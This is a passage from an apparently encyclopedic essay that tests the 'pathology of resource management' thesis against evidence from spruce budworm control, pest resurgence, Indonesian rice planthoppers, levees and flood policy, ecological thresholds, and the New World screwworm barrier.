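Later research partly supports both sides. Royama, Eveleigh and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms underlying spruce budworm outbreak processes as elucidated by a 14‐year study*, followed three New Brunswick plots from 1981 to 1994. They found that natural enemies caused most of the deaths that drove the decline, and that no single enemy dominated. Studies in Ontario found that loss of foliage also contributed.

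Royama's account fits the beginning of an outbreak less well. From 1992 to 2015, researchers placed captive-bred larvae in forests with few wild budworm. Under Royama's account, parasitoids should have become scarce before the next outbreak, but they were still killing very large numbers of the larvae as an outbreak began in Quebec. Other researchers found that females in sparse populations often fail to find mates. Both effects would keep a small population small until moths arrived from elsewhere, which again suggests a low state and a threshold.

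Pureswaran and colleagues concluded that no hypothesis had support in every detail. Three years later, Johns and colleagues considered the evidence for two states stronger, though many of them were working on a programme that depended on the two-state theory. The revived theory differs from Holling's in attributing the threshold mainly to parasitoids and the difficulty of finding mates, so it gives less reason to think that the threshold must disappear as the forest ages.

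### Treating hot spots early

New Brunswick began its Early Intervention Strategy in 2014, as a large budworm outbreak spread through neighbouring Quebec. The programme aims to find small areas where budworm are increasing and treat those areas before the insects damage trees or send out many moths. Under Royama's theory, this should be futile, because budworm populations rise together across the whole region and insects from outside would soon refill any treated patch.

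The programme's scientists described its first five years in *Positive Results of an Early Intervention Strategy* (2019). Each autumn and winter, crews cut branches at between 1,100 and 2,000 sites, and a laboratory washed out the larvae and counted them. An area that averaged seven or more larvae per branch was marked for treatment the following summer. Researchers had estimated from populations in Quebec that numbers above this threshold would probably keep growing. A computer program then designed spray blocks that would reach the most larvae for the money.

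The aircraft sprayed two insecticides that mainly affect caterpillars. They were *Bacillus thuringiensis kurstaki* (Btk), a soil bacterium, and tebufenozide, which makes caterpillars moult too early. The treated area grew from 4,500 hectares in 2014 to 199,000 in 2018, about a tenth of what the province had sprayed in an average year in the 1970s. Most areas did not need treatment again the next year.

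The number of larvae in the treated blocks fell by 38 to 39 per cent in 2015 and 2016 and by 60 per cent in 2017. Over the same three years, numbers rose by 75 to 105 per cent at untreated sites within three kilometres of a block, and by more at sites slightly further away. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of treatment, because crews chose sites with high counts, and an unusually high count from three branches will often be lower the next time even without treatment.

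The contrast at the provincial border is stronger evidence for the treatments. In 2018 aerial surveys found about 550 hectares of defoliation in New Brunswick and more than 2.5 million in the adjoining part of Quebec, where forests and weather are similar. But that year budworm larvae also fell by 43 to 63 per cent at untreated sites in New Brunswick, compared with 96 per cent at treated ones, and the scientists could not explain the general decline. Natural Resources Canada's *Joint Evaluation and Audit of the Spruce Budworm Early Intervention Strategy* (2022), which covers a programme that the department leads, credits the treatments with keeping populations below outbreak level. It also describes a natural crash in 2019 that reduced the need for spraying.

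The area treated in New Brunswick fell sharply after 2018, according to Forest Protection Limited, which carries out the spraying. WSHU (2025) reported in December 2025 that budworm there were still below the outbreak threshold, despite moths arriving from Quebec. Surveys and treatment continue with federal money.

Other places have followed. NTV's *Spruce Budworm early intervention control program to begin* (2025) reported that Newfoundland planned to treat up to 82,500 hectares in 2025. Maine sprayed about 240,000 acres (97,000 hectares) in 2025 and, according to The Maine Monitor, about 70,000 acres more in June 2026. The Maine Forest Service has since been signing up landowners for 2027. In May 2026 the Government of Nova Scotia (2026) announced treatment of 1,200 hectares beside Cape Breton Highlands National Park. Until recently the infestation had been confined to the park, where Parks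 Canada had declined to intervene early.

The strategy is already a counterexample to part of Holling and Meffe's argument. Managers kept monitoring after early success because the method depends on counting larvae at more than a thousand sites a year. It also uses far less insecticide than the old programme. The province's low populations after twelve years of treatment are evidence against Royama's theory, which implies that insects from outside would have swamped them. The unexplained decline of 2018 weakens this evidence.

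It is not yet known whether the strategy has avoided the loss of resilience or only delayed its consequences. In the model of Ludwig and colleagues, the tipping point falls as the forest matures, from 3.69 to 1.40 in the table, and then disappears. If real forests behave this way, managers will have to treat ever smaller populations and can never stop, but if parasitoids and the difficulty of finding mates set a more constant threshold, they can stop once Quebec's outbreak ends and moths no longer arrive. A fair test would be whether New Brunswick's forest then stays free of outbreaks without treatment, and how it fares in the next cycle, about 30 to 40 years later. For now, it is safer to say that the strategy has delayed the consequences, though a delay of one full cycle would greatly benefit the people who depend on the timber.

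Managers can also change the mix of trees in the forest. In 25 plots in northern New Brunswick, budworm ate less than 15 per cent of the fir foliage where broadleaved trees made up more than 80 per cent of the stand, and 58 to 71 per cent where they made up less than 40 per cent. Mixed stands support a greater variety of parasitoids, which may partly explain the difference. Planting or keeping more broadleaved trees would follow the golden rule more closely than spraying does, but Pureswaran and colleagues note that it would make harvesting less efficient.

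### Why pests rebound on farms

Spraying a crop can cause a pest outbreak within a single season. Insecticide often kills the pest's natural enemies as well as the pest. The pest usually recovers faster because the crop is still there to feed on, while its enemies have little to eat until the pest is common again. Entomologists call this rebound "resurgence".

In the 1920s, the mathematician Vito Volterra explained how killing both a pest and its predator can increase the number of pests. In the simplest model of the two species, the long-run average number of pests is m/b, where m is the predators' death rate and b measures how well they turn prey into offspring. This average does not depend on the pest's own growth rate. A spray that kills both species at an extra rate h raises it to (m + h)/b. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.25, the average rises by 50 per cent. Real fields are more complicated,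 and a spray that spares predators would not have this effect, which is one advantage of Btk over DDT.

Resistance makes the problem worse. Suppose one insect in 10,000 can survive a spray that kills 95 per cent of the others. Each treatment then multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible insects by 20. Resistant insects make up about 0.2 per cent of the survivors after one treatment, 4 per cent after two, 44 per cent after three and 94 per cent after four. Susceptible insects arriving from unsprayed land slow the spread of resistance, so spraying a whole region uniformly removes a useful source of variation.

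### The brown planthopper in Indonesia

The brown planthopper is a small insect that sucks sap from rice and can turn a field brown within days. It was a minor pest in Indonesia until the 1970s, when farmers began growing high-yielding rice with more fertiliser and subsidised insecticide. In 1977 the insect destroyed more than a million tonnes of rice. Resistant varieties reduced the damage, and Indonesia became self-sufficient in rice in 1984, but by 1986 planthoppers were again spreading through Java. At the time, the government was paying about 80 per cent of the price of insecticides, which cost it more than 100 million US dollars a year.

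Field research had shown that the sprays helped cause the outbreaks. Planthoppers lay their eggs inside the rice plant, where insecticide hardly reaches them, while the spiders and predatory bugs that eat planthoppers are exposed. The young therefore hatch into a field with few predators. William Settle and his colleagues later found that predators in Javanese rice fields build up early in the season by eating harmless insects that live on algae and decaying matter. Early spraying removes these predators before the planthoppers become a problem. Predators also arrived later where farmers planted large areas at the same time after a long dry fallow.

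In November 1986 President Suharto banned 57 insecticides from use on rice, and the government ended the subsidy by early 1989. It also began teaching farmers to inspect their fields and spray only when necessary. Insecticide use on rice fell by more than half over the next few years. The national harvest of unhusked rice rose from about 39.7 million tonnes in 1986 to 45.2 million in 1990, and the average yield from about 4.0 to 4.3 tonnes per hectare.

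These figures show that Indonesia could give up much of its spraying without losing rice, which is hard to explain if the insecticides had been holding the pest down. They do not prove that the ban raised yields, because farmers were also adopting a new resistant variety at the time. The government also responded to a crisis with less control, contrary to Holling and Meffe's prediction. But low insecticide use did not last. The national training programme ended in 1999, and pesticide companies marketed their products heavily in the countryside. Large planthopper outbreaks returned in 2010 and 2011, infesting more than 200,000 hectares in a year. The geographer Craig Thorburn blamed them on wavering government support and renewed spraying. The damage was severe in parts of Java, though the national harvest fell by only about 1 per cent in 2011.

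## Flood control and the growth of damage behind levees

A levee, or dike, is a bank that keeps a river or the sea off the land behind it, up to a height its builders choose. Like fire crews, levees stop small events but not the largest ones. When water comes over the top or breaks through, the flood may do more damage than if nobody had built the levee. This could have a physical cause, because cutting a river off from its floodplain makes its floods higher. It could also have a social cause, because people who no longer see small floods forget the danger and build on the protected land. Only the physical process changes the river, so only that process could be a loss of resilience in Holling's sense.

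### Higher floods on the Mississippi

A river in flood normally spreads over its floodplain, which stores some of the water and releases it slowly. Levees take away that storage. Confined to less room, the river stands higher for the same flow, and the flood wave travels downstream faster and loses less of its peak. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, cite an analysis of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa that found abrupt and generally large increases in flood levels where people had built levees.

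Some of the water that levees hold back ends up on other people's land. Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, ran a global river model with and without levees and found that levees greatly reduced flooding overall but increased it along unprotected stretches. A town that builds a levee therefore gives its neighbours a reason to build one, much as a farmer who sprays makes it harder for the farm next door to stop spraying.

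The longest record of the physical process comes from the lower Mississippi. Flow measurements there begin in the late nineteenth century, when engineers were already confining the river, so they cannot show how it behaved before. *Climatic control of Mississippi River flood hazard amplified by river engineering* (Munoz, Giosan and colleagues, 2018) extended the record back to about 1500 using mud cores from three oxbow lakes, which are old bends that the river has cut off. Fine mud settles in these lakes in ordinary years, and large floods carry in coarser sediment. The researchers matched the coarse layers to floods measured at Vicksburg and used the match to estimate the size of older floods. They also examined 35 oaks in south-east Missouri, because an oak that stands in floodwater during the growing season forms abnormal wood that year.

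Munoz and colleagues found that the Mississippi's hundred-year flood, the flow it has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in any year, was 20 per cent larger in 1897–2015, after the engineering, than in 1500–1800, with a margin of error of 7 points. Climate could explain some of this, since the river's floods vary with slow changes in the surface temperature of the North Atlantic. A statistical model of that relationship, fitted to 20 floods from before 1800, predicted a rise of 5 per cent, with a margin of error of 6 points. The researchers attributed the other three-quarters of the increase to human activity.

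That share is uncertain. The difference between the two figures is 15 points, with an error of about 9 if the two errors are independent. Anything the climate model missed counts as human influence, and the model explained only 35 per cent of the variation in flood size before 1800 and left out recent greenhouse warming. The human share also includes the effect of ploughing up the river basin, but the timing makes engineering more likely to be the main cause. Farming had spread decades before floods began to exceed the climate prediction around 1900, when engineers were building levees and cutting off bends.

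A river that has lost its floodplain is less able to absorb a shock, which is close to what Holling meant by a loss of resilience. But the Mississippi record shows no sign of a threshold, and peaks should fall again if engineers restore some of the floodplain. The delta fits his argument better. Floods used to build up the sinking land with sediment, and as Munoz and colleagues note, confining the river has sped up the loss of land there. The height of the delta is a slow variable that can't be judged by whether a levee kept the land dry in a given year.

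### White's argument and a model town

The American geographer Gilbert White described the social process in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). He wrote that floods are acts of God, "but flood losses are largely acts of man", a line quoted in *Gilbert F. White, PhD* by ASFPM, the American association of floodplain managers. White argued that engineers had concentrated on holding water back and neglected other remedies, such as keeping buildings off low ground. Flood protection tends to attract building and make people less aware of the danger, so the rare flood that gets through does more damage. Researchers now call this the "levee effect".

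Di Baldassarre and colleagues turned this into a set of equations about an imaginary town. The town grows fastest close to the river, where trade is best. A flood destroys part of it and frightens the survivors, who move away from the water or, if they can afford to, raise the levees. Their awareness of the danger then fades by half in about 15 years, and the town creeps back. The share of the town that a flood destroys is

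F = 1 − exp(−(W + ξH)/(αD)) if W + ξH > H, and otherwise zero

Here W is how far the river would rise above its banks without levees, H is the height of the levees and D is the town's distance from the river, all in metres. The constant ξ is the extra rise that each metre of levee causes, and α reflects how quickly damage falls with distance. Di Baldassarre and colleagues set ξ at 0.5 and α at 0.01. A 6-metre levee adds 3 metres to every flood, so it protects the town only against natural rises of up to 3 metres. Suppose the town stood 1,500 metres from the river before it had levees and later moved to 1,000 metres.

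| Natural rise of the river | No levee, town at 1,500 m | 6 m levee, town at 1,500 m | 6 m levee, town at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 12% destroyed | None | None |
| 4 m | 23% destroyed | 37% destroyed | 50% destroyed |

The levee prevents the smaller flood but more than doubles the damage from the larger one. About half of the increase comes from higher water and half from the town's move.

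When Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the full model for 2,000 years, a town that could afford levees had few but very destructive floods. A town that could not afford them flooded often, but lost less each time and settled at a fairly constant distance from the river. The durability of the levees determined which town grew more. The protected town did worst if its levees lost half their height in 200 years, and best if they lost only about 5 per cent, even though its rare floods were still the most destructive.

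Both mechanisms are assumptions of the model, so it can show how they might combine but not that they exist. Di Baldassarre and colleagues called the model an educated hypothesis and pointed to real places that resemble it. In Occhiobello, on the river Po in Italy, the population grew as the levees rose, until a levee failed in 1951. People then built higher levees, and the population began to grow again. A survey of 400 people in flood-prone parts of the Alps gives some support to the assumption about memory: 90 per cent named past floods as the main source of their awareness, and only 5 per cent mentioned official information.

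There is much less evidence about how memory of floods fades over generations. Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, fitted a related model to about two centuries of data from Dresden. They found that data on awareness mattered most for fitting the model accurately, but they had survey figures on awareness for only four years, all since 2002.

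### How large is the levee effect?

Levees seem to attract building. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared American land behind new levees with unprotected land, before and after the levees were built. The levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50 per cent, and the effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined data on thousands of levee systems with some 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth sped up more on the protected floodplain than in the surrounding county, most clearly in the central and western states.

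The newest global figures are larger but harder to interpret. In *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that economic output per unit of floodplain area grew 4.51 times as fast between 2000 and 2020 where defences could withstand at least a hundred-year flood as where they could not withstand a ten-year flood. They attributed the gap to the levee effect, but governments also build the best defences where they expect growth. Georgic and Klaiber's before-and-after comparison handles this problem much better.

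The effect is not inevitable. Ding and colleagues found signs that American laws and regulations had gradually reversed it. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) described research finding that floodplains had received less new housing since 2000 than expected. But regulation can have side effects. According to *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024), official flood maps can create a false sense of security, with new development concentrated just outside the mapped danger zone.

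More building behind a levee does not necessarily increase total risk. Suppose a levee reduces flooding from once in ten years to once in a hundred, and building then triples the damage from each flood. If a flood used to cost 100 million dollars, the average yearly loss falls from 10 million to 3 million, while the loss in a single flood rises to 300 million. The average would increase only if the damage per flood grew more than tenfold. Many accounts of the levee effect infer from growing exposure that total risk also grows, a claim that needs much more evidence.

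Studies of particular places fit this arithmetic. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study which found that levees in the Sny Island district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million in flood damage a year, but that a levee failure could cause far worse long-term damage than having no levee. Barendrecht and colleagues cite work on Rome and Bangladesh in which societies that relied on levees had lower average losses than those that adapted in other ways, but were more prone to catastrophe. That trade-off is bad for a town that one flood could ruin, though it may be good for a country that can pay to rebuild the town.

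Zhao and colleagues estimate that levees worldwide have shielded a large part of the floodplain population and slowed the growth in the number of people exposed, but that rapid population growth has largely cancelled the gain. Floods affect about as many people in protected areas as they did in earlier decades without levees. Many of those people would have lived near rivers anyway, so the levee effect accounts for only part of that number. *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025), by Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues, adds that the size of the effect depends heavily on how households behave, which planners rarely know, so a single figure for it would be of little use to them.

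### When disaster strikes twice

Another way to test flood management is to compare two disasters in the same place. Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, collected 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, with the two events in each pair an average of 16 years apart. For each pair, experts rated the changes in severity, the people and property exposed, their vulnerability, and the harm done.

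The harm decreased in 20 pairs and increased in 13. Vulnerability had fallen in all 20, usually because of better warnings, emergency services or precautions. But the second event was also milder in ten of them, about equally severe in eight and worse in only two.

One of these was Barcelona, where a heavy rainstorm in 1995 cost 33.6 million euros and a heavier one in 2018 cost 3.5 million. Between the two, the city spent about 136 million on structures such as sewers and installed a system that monitored rain and water levels in real time. The other was the Danube in Germany and Austria. Its peak flow was 7,700 cubic metres per second in 2002 and 10,100 in 2013, yet damage fell from 4 billion euros to 2.3 billion. The two countries had spent about 3.6 billion on defences, warnings and other measures, and had introduced new building codes. Both successes involved more control, but they combined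 several methods with continued monitoring of the river or the rain, which is closer to Holling's account of warm-blooded animals than to a levee that nobody inspects.

In seven pairs of events, the second was much more severe than the first. Harm increased in six of these pairs and did not fall in the seventh. In Malmö, Sweden, a rainstorm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers in 2014 and cost 66 million euros, compared with 6 million for an earlier storm. Kreibich and colleagues blamed such failures partly on structures that stop working beyond their design limit and partly on people's habit of preparing for the previous disaster.

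This is not quite evidence for the pathology, because a much larger flood would also do more damage in a valley without levees, and the study has no unmanaged places for comparison. Some of its findings count against premise 4, that managers relax after success. Management had improved by the second event in 71 per cent of the pairs. But the first disaster probably prompted much of that improvement, so we can infer little from the pairs about places that have gone a century without a disaster.

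Di Baldassarre and others argue that reservoirs have a similar effect. A new reservoir ends minor shortages, so farms and cities expand and come to depend on the extra water, until a long drought empties it and hurts more people than before. Cape Town may be an example. A new dam began supplying the city in 2009, and the drought of 2015–2018 nearly emptied its reservoirs. But that drought lasted four years, twice as long as the earlier drought it was compared with, so it might have emptied them even if demand had stayed the same. California is a more suggestive case, because its droughts of 1987–1992 and 2011–2016 were about equally severe. The later one did more harm because more people and property were exposed, even though people were less vulnerable.

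### The Netherlands

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and more than half of it could flood without dikes. Dutch engineers had warned before the Second World War that some sea dikes were too low. In 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes and killed 1,836 people. The government responded with far more control, closing off most of the south-western estuaries with dams and barriers and requiring the defences of the most populous stretch of coast to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. No comparable disaster has happened since, even though the population behind the dikes has grown substantially.

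A supporter of Holling and Meffe could fairly reply that the great shock has not yet arrived. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would still get through 70 years without failure 93 per cent of the time. But the Dutch have avoided the neglect that is supposed to follow success. Regional water boards, some of them centuries old, raise their own taxes to maintain the dikes, and national law requires regular safety checks. In 2017, after more than 60 years without a major flood disaster, the government introduced stricter standards. In the model of Di Baldassarre and colleagues, the protected town prospered when its levees hardly decayed. The Netherlands looks much more like that town than like the one that let its levees crumble.

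Policy for the rivers did change, however. In 1995 the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people because of high water on the Rhine and Meuse. The dikes held, but raising them again would have let the water stand higher above the land behind them. From 2006 the government instead carried out Room for the River, a programme costing about 2.3 billion euros at more than 30 places, mostly along the branches of the Rhine. Workers moved dikes inland, lowered floodplains, dug side channels and removed obstacles. At Nijmegen they moved a dike back about 350 metres and dug a new channel, which lowers the water there by about 35 centimetres in the most extreme floods. In one polder, an area of low land enclosed by dikes, farmers rebuilt their houses on mounds so that the river could flood the fields in an emergency.

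Room for the River kept the dikes and strengthened some of them. It also kept the practice of choosing a maximum flow and designing the whole system to carry it. The target for the Rhine where it enters the country rose from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres per second. The programme reversed part of the physical mechanism by giving the river back some storage, but it left the social one almost untouched because nearly all the land behind the dikes is meant to stay as dry as before. It follows the golden rule only within limits that engineers set, which may be the most a densely populated delta can accept.

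The Dutch safety record shows that a rich, well-organised country can protect millions of people on flood-prone land for decades, so tight control does not have to fail within a lifetime. The record does not show that the controlled ecosystems kept their resilience, and some did not. After engineers cut the Volkerak and Zoommeer off from the tides in 1987, the new freshwater lake developed repeated blooms of toxic blue-green algae. In the Eastern Scheldt, a barrier that normally stays open preserved the tide but weakened the currents that used to rebuild the sandbanks, so the tidal flats where birds feed are slowly eroding. Since 2018, managers have sometimes left the sluices of another closed estuary, the Haringvliet, slightly open so that migratory fish can pass.

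Giving rivers more room does not automatically repair this kind of damage. Question of Cities' *Giving rivers room to move* argues that programmes such as the Dutch Room for the River have typically concentrated on flood protection and missed chances to help wildlife, although that programme also officially aimed to improve the landscape. Knox (2022) reviewed restored floodplains and found that dams and other upstream controls severely limited the results in Europe. Side channels do little for flood-dependent species if the river no longer floods. In the United States, levee removal projects had covered less than 1 per cent of total levee length.

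Farmers have drained the Dutch peatlands for about a thousand years. As the peat dries out and decays, the land sinks, in some places by up to a centimetre a year. Lower land needs more pumping and would flood more deeply if a dike failed, and the sea is rising. Raising the water table would slow the sinking but make the fields too wet for the dairy farms that drainage made possible.

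## The record of control and of management that allows variation

Fire suppression, budworm spraying and levees each fit some of Holling and Meffe's premises and contradict others. These cases are well known partly because they went wrong. To judge how often tight control fails, and whether looser management does better, researchers would also have to count controlled ecosystems that have received little attention.

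### Cases chosen because they failed

Holling's 23 cases show a pattern among troubled systems, but not how often the same kind of control went well. Suppose a country has 1,000 managed forests and fisheries, 800 of them tightly controlled, and 5 per cent of both the tightly controlled ones and the rest collapse within a generation. A researcher who studied only the 50 collapses would find that 40 had been tightly controlled, even though tight control did not affect the chance of collapse.

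Agencies also tend to tighten control where an ecosystem is already in trouble, so control and collapse would often occur together even if control did no harm. The early success in premise 2 may be overstated for a similar reason. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, pointed out that environmental problems usually attract attention at their worst, and that milder conditions tend to follow whatever anyone does. This probably made New Brunswick's budworm treatments look more effective than they were.

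Resilience is hard to measure before a collapse. The direct test would be to subject a forest to larger and larger shocks until it failed, but nobody who depends on the forest would allow that. *Resilience and Resource Management* adds changes in the sizes of vegetation patches to the warning signs already seen in lakes and seas. But according to *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss*, even long monitoring records may contain few signs before an irreversible shift begins. Researchers are then tempted to infer the loss of resilience from the collapse it is supposed to explain, which is circular.

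Defenders of the pathology thesis can also explain away almost any success, such as the Dutch dikes, by saying that the great shock is still to come. They can avoid this by committing to a prediction in advance. For example, they might predict that the next severe drought will kill twice as large a share of the trees in forests where crews have suppressed fire as in similar forests where they have not. That prediction could turn out to be false, and testing it requires measurements from both kinds of forest before the drought.

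### The search for thresholds

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) draws on 36 meta-analyses rather than hand-picked cases. Each meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, and together they include more than 4,600 measured effects of human pressures on natural communities. If thresholds are common, these effects should stay small as pressure rises and then become disproportionately large and variable.

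Hillebrand and colleagues rarely found this pattern. In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the size of the response changed with the strength of the pressure, but responses mostly grew larger and more variable gradually. They concluded that researchers are unlikely to be able to quantify a safe operating space, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to apply the results of Carpenter and colleagues by keeping a lake or a fishery a known distance from its threshold.

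Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on simulated data, where a modest amount of random variation was enough to hide a real threshold. Their study is therefore strong evidence that managers cannot expect to find thresholds in ordinary field data, but much weaker evidence that thresholds are rare.

Defenders of thresholds welcomed the new method but replied that the accumulated evidence for thresholds was sound. Some of that evidence comes from records much longer than most experiments. The papers introduced in *Special feature* used sediments to identify several past occasions when ecosystems reorganised under outside pressure. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* lists apparent shifts in lakes, coral reefs, oceans and regional climates, and one in a whole-lake experiment. Researchers sought out these examples, which therefore show that abrupt shifts happen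 but not how often.

Neither side tested the pathology itself. The meta-analyses measured the effects of adding a pressure, whereas Holling and Meffe were concerned with the effects of removing variation. A weaker form of their argument does not depend on thresholds. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release about the study, Hillebrand warned that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, until they forget what a healthy ecosystem looked like. The slow exhaustion of the German spruce soils is an example of such damage.

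Sudden losses can occur without a threshold between stable states. *Clustered warming tolerances* describes how similar heat limits can cause many species to disappear at about the same time. In that case, the risk should stop growing once the warming stops. A plantation of one species and one age is an extreme case of clustered limits. Making a forest uniform can therefore make its losses more abrupt even if it has only one stable state.

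### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a hard case for both sides because control worked across a continent for decades and then failed. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals. Its maggots eat the flesh, which enlarges the wound and attracts more flies, and an untreated animal usually dies. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) cites a 1935 government survey that found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone. Ranchers who left their animals unchecked for more than two days could expect heavy losses.

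A female screwworm mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch. Factories therefore breed the flies in huge numbers, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft. If S sterile males compete on equal terms with W wild ones, the fertile share of matings is W/(S + W). If the wild population would otherwise grow fivefold in each generation, it shrinks only when sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than four to one.

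| Generation | Wild males, with 9 million sterile males released each generation | Wild males, with 3 million released |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

With nine million, the ratio of sterile to wild males rises as wild flies become scarce, and the population soon dies out. With three million, three-quarters of the matings in the first generation produce no offspring, but the wild population still grows. This method of control therefore has its own threshold, and a programme with no sterile flies in reserve can fall below it when the wild population surges.

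Real releases are much less efficient than this. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias put the average efficacy of releases at roughly 1.7 per cent in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (2019). The campaign began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962. Many accounts date eradication in the United States to 1966, but the south-west had about 95,600 cases in 1972. The flies had multiplied during the preceding warm, wet year, despite releases averaging 135 million a week. The last locally acquired case of that era was in 1982.

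Cold weather between 1976 and 1980 greatly helped the eradication. One critic, Readshaw, thought the weather mattered so much that he called the eradication a "grand delusion" and expected outbreaks to return when the weather favoured the flies. Gutierrez and colleagues calculated that conditions in 2007, 2009 and 2010 would have favoured large outbreaks in Texas, but none occurred, so for a generation tight control did what its supporters said it would.

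The programme pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién, the jungle on Panama's border with Colombia. COPEG, a joint US–Panamanian organisation, maintained a barrier of sterile flies there. In February 2023 officials faced about 800 cases in Darién province, according to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026). In April 2023 COPEG decided to raise production from 20 million flies a week to 100 million. It reached that rate in November 2024, the same month Mexico confirmed its first cases.

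Gutierrez and colleagues cite field estimates that screwworm populations in the tropics double every 54 to 139 days. At those rates, the wild flies could have doubled four to eleven times during the nineteen-month wait if they found enough wounds, while the supply of sterile flies grew fivefold.

Officials confirmed the first case of the current American screwworm outbreak in Texas on 3 June 2026. By mid-November there had been 139 cases, 53 of them confirmed that month (Gilmer Mirror, *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states*, 2026). By the start of December there were restrictions on moving livestock in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Scott, *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico*, 2026). The outbreak is far larger further south, where Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human ones by October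 (Gibbs, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, 2026).

Davies (2026) reported in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response in late November. Reuters puts the combined output of Panama and Mexico at about 150 million flies a week, while experts recommend 500 million. The current output is barely more than the number that failed to prevent the 1972 outbreak. Mexico opened its new plant in June 2026, more than 18 months after its first case. The United States has no plant yet, but the one it is building in Texas should start production in spring 2027.

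### Pathology or lapsed upkeep?

The screwworm case fits premise 4 well. Keeping the barrier at Panama was efficient because the isthmus is narrow, but everything to the north then depended on one barrier with very little spare capacity. The old fly factory in Texas had closed. Ranchers no longer had to check every animal for screwworm maggots, and many had never seen one. *Of cattle and humans* (Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer, 2026) adds that monitoring declined during the coronavirus pandemic.

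Premise 3 fits less well. The fly is returning to land it used to occupy, and there is no sign that decades without it made cattle or deer less able to survive it. The American outbreak is also much smaller than the infestations of the 1930s. The number of hosts may have grown, since Texas had 6.5 million cattle in 1974 and 12.3 million in 2016, an increase that Gutierrez and colleagues attribute only partly to eradication. More cattle mean more wounds, somewhat as an unburned forest means more fuel. These figures are for Texas, though, and the barrier that failed was in Panama.

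Frias and colleagues blame the breakdown largely on illegal cattle trafficking and ranching, and on forest clearing for pasture. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, also links the fly's return to organised crime. In humid country a female usually flies only a few kilometres, but a truck can carry an infested cow hundreds of kilometres past the barrier. It is plausible, though speculative, that eradication encouraged some of this ranching by making it more profitable, much as a levee encourages building.

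On present evidence, lapsed upkeep explains the failure better than lost resilience, although Holling and Meffe predicted this kind of lapse. The coming campaign will partly test this explanation. If 500 million flies a week push the screwworm back to Panama, the land has probably not become much easier to invade. If the campaign needs far more, larger herds or warmer winters may have changed the conditions, and researchers would have to separate their effects.

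The screwworm case also shows why a later failure does not prove that control was a mistake. Texas went more than forty years without an established infestation, and before that ranchers had tried living with the fly.

### Which variation is critical?

Read literally, the golden rule would require managers to retain screwworm outbreaks, which are as natural as fires and floods. Hardly anyone wants that, so "critical" has to be defined in a way that excludes them, and for a better reason than that people dislike them. One workable reading is that variation is critical if it provides something the ecosystem needs and can't get any other way, as ground fires do in a dry pine forest.

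Some cases, such as screwworm eradication, are hard to judge even on this reading. Potter mentions estimates that screwworm killed 60 to 80 per cent of the white-tailed deer in Texas in the 1930s and 1940s. If these are right, eradication removed one of the strongest limits on deer numbers. Whether that variation was critical depends on how the extra deer affect the vegetation and whether hunters or predators have replaced the fly as a limit. An agency responsible for cattle has little reason to investigate this.

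Managers who want a numerical target often use the natural range of variation. They reconstruct from tree scars, pollen and sediment how often past disturbances happened and how large or severe they were, then try to keep the ecosystem within that range. The range depends on the period they choose and on whether they count people as part of nature, since Indigenous burning helped produce many of the fire records that managers now use as a baseline.

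Climate change makes the past a less reliable guide. Moore and Schindler (2022), in *Getting ahead of climate change for ecological adaptation and resilience*, report that land species are moving towards the poles by an average of 17 kilometres a decade, and marine species by 72. They suggest that a species following its climate into new territory might count as "proactively native" rather than as an invader. A manager who applied the golden rule by trying to hold a reserve within its historical range of species would suppress the change that lets those species survive, which would be another form of command and control.

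Moore and Schindler propose protecting the processes that create variety rather than a particular list of species or habitats. In Alaska, salmon from different tributaries have good and bad years at different times, which steadies the catch for the whole river system without anyone controlling it. Keeping the full range of tributaries also means that managers don't have to predict which will do best in a warmer climate. Such predictions are often poor. In one study of European birds they cite, observed changes in where species lived differed markedly from the forecasts for 90 per cent of the species.

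This version of the rule is more useful in a changing climate but harder to enforce. A court or an auditor can check whether a forest has burned within its historical range much more easily than whether an agency has kept enough options open, and no agency can keep them all open.

### Learning by experiment

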